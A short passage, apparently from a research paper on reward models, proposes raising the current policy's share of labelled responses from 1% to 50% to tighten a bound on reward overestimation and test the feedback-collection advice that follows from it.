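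The team could also extend the earlier test of fresh labels by raising the current policy's share of the labelled responses from 1% to 50%, which would lower the upper limit on $\sqrt C$ from 10 to 1.4. If the overestimate also fell steadily, and the decline held for new policies trained against each reward model, the result would directly support the advice on collecting feedback that follows from the bound.
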